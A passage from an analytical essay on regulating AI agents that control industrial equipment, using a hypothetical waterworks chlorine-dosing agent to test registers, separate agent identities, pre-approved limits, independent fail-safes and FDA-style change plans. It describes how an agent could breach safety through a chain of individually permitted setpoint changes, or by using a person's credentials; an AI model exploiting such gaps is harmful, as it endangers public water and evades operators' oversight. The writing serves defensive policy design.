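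Draft wording in IEC 62443 defines security as freedom from unauthorised access and from "unauthorized or accidental change, destruction or loss". Under this definition, an agent that deleted a controller's configuration by mistake would cause a security failure even if no attacker was involved. An agent that set a poor chlorine dose probably wouldn't, because the only change in the control system would be to a setpoint it was allowed to move.

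Belliardi accepts that AI in manufacturing must still meet the current standards, but doubts that they are enough. Agents can change roles, their failures may not be reproducible, and fixing one fault may mean retraining the whole model. Belliardi also thinks security standards for AI are further behind than those for functional safety. This doesn't really contradict the society's position. IEC 62443 can already limit who reaches a controller, but someone still has to specify how to test an agent and what to log.

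### The coalition's two proposals

The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, asked CISA in October 2026 to issue a binding operational directive on OT. The directive would require each federal agency to name a senior official or office responsible for OT, according to *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* (Mascellino, 2026). It would also set a baseline for inventories, network segmentation, remote access, configuration management, incident preparation and recovery. None of these basic controls is specific to AI agents.

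A CISA directive on operational technology could not bind a water company, because the law behind it covers only federal civilian agencies, as Ampyx Cyber's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?* explains. An inspector general concluded that CISA has no means of enforcing its directives even on those agencies. By the June 2025 deadline for a directive on cloud security, 88 of the 102 agencies the inspector general counted had not adopted all the mandatory policies, and 78 still hadn't in February 2026.

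The coalition's director argues that guidance alone hasn't worked, citing a finding that only seven of 22 agencies had fully met the requirements to inventory their networked devices. But the White House had already imposed those requirements, Greig reports, so the figure is also evidence that another mandate might not work. A directive's indirect effects are a better argument for it. It would make someone at each agency answerable, and federal buyers could demand equipment that meets the baseline, which utilities could then buy too.

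John Gallagher of the security vendor Viakoo complains that the coalition doesn't call for patching. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, another security vendor, replies that many industrial devices can't be patched quickly, so agencies also need to limit how far an intruder can move (Mascellino).

The coalition's November recommendations are broader and mostly concern attackers who use AI. Based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, the coalition asks Congress and the administration to strengthen basic security, support AI-based defences in OT and improve resilience (OT Cyber Coalition). Supporting AI-based defences would put more AI into plants, so it would need its own limits if the defensive tools could disconnect equipment.

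John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, calls the recommendations great advice that operators needed 15 or 20 years ago. He objects that many old systems can't be replaced, or even isolated, without disrupting the service. The IT Nerd reports that the coalition does ask for protections for equipment that can't be patched and for funding for poorer operators, which would answer part of his objection if the money arrives.

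NIST's draft list of attacks on agents (NIST, 2026), published in November, is open for comment until 18 December. It would give operators and vendors common terms for attacks such as hidden instructions, but it would not set rules on what an agent may do.

| Proposal | Main subject | Status in December 2026 | Route to binding a utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays for agents | An organisation's own agents | Planned, with no draft listed | A contract or a regulator |
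| NIST identity project | An organisation's own agents | Demonstration planned | A contract or a regulator |
| NIST infrastructure profile | AI in essential services | Concept note | A contract or a regulator |
| IEC 63718 | Industrial agents | Part 1 in progress | A contract or a regulator |
| IEC 62443 revisions | OT security in general | 11 parts in progress | A contract or a regulator |
| Coalition's directive | Basic security of federal OT | Request to CISA, which declined to comment | None directly |
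| Coalition's recommendations | Attackers who use AI | Advice to Congress and the administration | New laws or conditions on funding |

None of these drafts yet contains a complete rule for an agent that controls equipment. Four mechanisms could provide one. Parts of them already appear in the guidance on agentic AI from CISA and its partners and in Singapore's voluntary addendum.

### A register and an identity for each agent

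A register would list every agent with its owner, model and prompt versions, tools and authority. Authority is the most useful entry, because an inspector can see what could go wrong from an entry such as "may write two setpoints, alone, within these limits, until 31 March".

Operators already fail to keep ordinary inventories up to date, so they may not keep a register of agents current either. The agentic guidance's solution is to refuse access to any agent missing from the register. This doesn't catch an agent that uses a person's login, such as a coding tool on a contractor's laptop.

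Giving each agent its own identity makes it easier to forbid and detect an agent's use of an operator's credentials. It also lets the plant cut off a misbehaving agent without locking out the operator. Critics could fairly reply that identifying the sender of a bad command doesn't improve the command, and that the remedy isn't new. NIST staff write that many of these problems have troubled identity systems for decades. Even so, a plant has to be able to tell agents from staff before it can enforce limits on the agents.

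### Approving limits instead of each action

The most important proposal for an agent that acts often is to approve its operating limits once instead of approving each command. The limits have to be complete, though, and a rule that looks cautious may not be cautious in practice.

Suppose the engineers at the imaginary works replace all their chlorine limits with a single rule that the agent may move the setpoint by no more than 0.02 milligrams per litre every five minutes. That is less than half the step they allowed before. But in two hours the agent could make 24 such changes, lowering the setpoint by 0.48 milligrams per litre. If it started at 0.55, it could reach 0.07, which is almost no chlorine, without breaking the rule.

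The table shows the setpoint if the agent lowers it as fast as each version of the rule allows. The bounds of 0.40 to 0.70 and the hourly limit of 0.10 are the works' original values.

| Time | Step limit only | Step limit and bounds | Step limit, bounds and hourly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2:30 p.m. | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 3:00 p.m. | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3:30 p.m. | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
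| 4:00 p.m. | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The absolute bounds provide most of the protection. With the cumulative limit, the agent reaches 0.40 at 3:15 instead of 2:40, which gives an operator 35 more minutes to notice. Like the fallback, the agent should be exempt from this limit when it raises the chlorine back towards 0.55. Otherwise, it could use up its allowance just before a storm.

None of these limits helps if a sensor fails. Suppose the controller's chlorine sensor sticks at 0.60 while the setpoint is 0.50. The controller will keep slowing the dosing pump, and water with hardly any chlorine will leave the works even though the setpoint never changed. The existing condition that two sensors must agree would stop the agent from making changes, but the controller would keep using the stuck sensor's reading.

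The works needs an independent fail-safe with its own sensor, logic and valve. If the chlorine in the outgoing water stayed below 0.35 mg/L for ten minutes, the fail-safe could close its valve to the reservoir. A reservoir holding eight hours of supply would give staff about that long to fix the fault. Neither the agent nor the gate should be able to switch the fail-safe off.

The limits need an expiry date because the conditions they were based on can change. Engineers who approved 0.40 in May may not have considered autumn floods, or a new housing estate at the far end of the network. After 90 days, say, the agent would go back to only giving advice and the setpoint would return to 0.55 unless an engineer had renewed the limits. The expiry should fall on a weekday morning, so that staff are in the control room to take over if the approval lapses. Renewal could easily become a formality,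 so the engineer should have to review the blocked commands and the lowest chlorine readings near customers' taps before signing.

### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

Even complete limits on each setpoint can allow a harmful combination, such as the low chlorine and full reservoir described earlier. Chlorine decays as water travels, roughly according to

C = C₀e^(−kt)

where C₀ is the concentration leaving the works, t is the travel time and k is the rate of decay. Suppose k is 0.02 per hour, the furthest tap gets its water after 30 hours, and the engineers want at least 0.20 milligrams per litre there. Water that leaves at 0.40 arrives at about 0.22, which is acceptable.

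Now the agent keeps the reservoir fuller, which its limits allow, and the water takes 40 hours to arrive. The same dose arrives at about 0.18, below the target.

The remedy is a joint limit on the chlorine setpoint and the reservoir level. The gate can calculate the lowest safe setpoint as 0.20e^(kt), which is about 0.36 for a 30-hour journey and 0.45 for a 40-hour one. It should refuse any setpoint below that figure or below 0.40, whichever is higher. It must also refuse any change in the reservoir level that would put the current setpoint below the limit. Otherwise, the agent could lower the chlorine first and fill the reservoir afterwards.

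This works because the agent controls only two setpoints, so engineers have one pair to examine. With twenty setpoints, they would have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before considering the order of the moves. Approving limits in advance therefore works well for an agent with few tools but poorly for one with many, unless the fail-safe catches every dangerous outcome regardless of cause.

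### Re-approval and the FDA's change plans

A new model, prompt or tool still needs review even when an agent's actions are limited. But if every edit needs a signature, engineers may soon sign without reading. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a vendor's commentary, recommends saving human approval for "rare, high-impact steps". That is sensible, but somebody has to decide beforehand which steps those are.

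The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans to authorise some changes to medical devices in advance. Congress gave them a clear legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer submits the plan with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. The EU AI Act's rule on predetermined changes is based on the same idea.

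The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

- A description of modifications states which specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A modification protocol sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the results a new version must achieve.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

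For the dosing agent, the description might allow minor updates to the same model and changes to the prompt's wording that don't change its goal. The protocol might require replaying 200 recorded days, testing the agent on a set of simulated sensor faults, and running it for a week in which it only gives advice. The impact assessment would have to cover, for example, whether an agent that reads forecasts better is also easier to fool with a false one. A model from a different vendor, or any tool that can write to the plant, would fall outside the plan and need fresh approval.

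Suppose the works expects 12 model updates, 30 prompt edits and 10 new tools in a year, an average of one approval a week. If the plan covered 40 of these 52 changes, engineers would fully review only the other 12. For the 40, they would check only that the tests had passed, so skipping the full review is safe only if the tests are good.

The method is easier to apply to medical devices than to a waterworks. The FDA reviews the plan before a device goes on sale, whereas most of the codes discussed here provide no equivalent review of a plant's agent. The manufacturer usually controls the device's software, but a waterworks that uses a hosted model may not know that the model has been updated. A manufacturer can also often test a new version on records from thousands of patients at many hospitals, while a waterworks has records from only one river and one network, which may include only a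 handful of serious storms.

A bad chlorine dose also reaches the whole town, and nobody drinking the water reviews it first, whereas many AI medical devices inform a doctor, who can disregard a strange result for one patient. An FDA plan covers changes to a product, not its moment-to-moment control of a public service. The precedent therefore supports pre-approved updates, but a plant would still need the gate, the fail-safe and its own decision about when to install each version.

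### Cost to small utilities

This work could be too much for a utility with five employees. Suppose setting the limits takes 60 hours, four renewals take eight hours each, and 12 model updates take six hours each. That comes to 164 hours in the first year, or €8,200 at €50 an hour. An agent that cut a €30,000 chlorine bill by a tenth would save only €3,000, so the utility would lose money.

For water dosing, the cost is mostly a reason not to use the agent. A utility that can't afford to supervise software that doses its water should keep the ordinary controller, which needs none of this work. The same agent might be worthwhile for pumping, where mistakes are usually easier to correct and saving a tenth of a €200,000 electricity bill would cover the cost of the work twice over.

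If ten utilities used the same agent and split the work of testing each update, each would need about 99 hours instead of 164. Each would still need its own limits, because those depend on the town's pipes and river. Regulators could reduce the work further by publishing a template and by exempting advice-only agents from every requirement except the register.

### Whether basic controls must come first

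Lee argues that operators need to see what is happening in their plants before they add AI. Many already can't find the cause of an incident, and an agent would add decisions that nobody recorded. Lee's company, Dragos, reports that organisations with comprehensive OT monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, against 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and well-monitored companies are probably better at security in other ways too, so the whole gap can't be credited to monitoring. The argument is still persuasive for a plant that doesn't know what is connected to its network, because an intruder could reach the pumps through a connection the operator doesn't know about.

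This argument is less persuasive as a reason to postpone rules on agents. Boards and investors are already pushing companies to adopt AI, and Lee reports that this leaves less time for testing. A register, a separate identity and a log of every command that reaches the gate would themselves provide visibility. Lee also worries that an AI vendor might suddenly disappear, and the register would help by showing which parts of the plant relied on that vendor.

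Fixing basic security first matters more for an individual operator than for a standards body. A plant with default passwords and no asset inventory should fix both problems before it lets an agent write a setpoint, and a code could make that a condition of the agent's authority. But if a standards body waited for every small utility to finish the basics, it would probably publish its rules for agents long after utilities had started using them.
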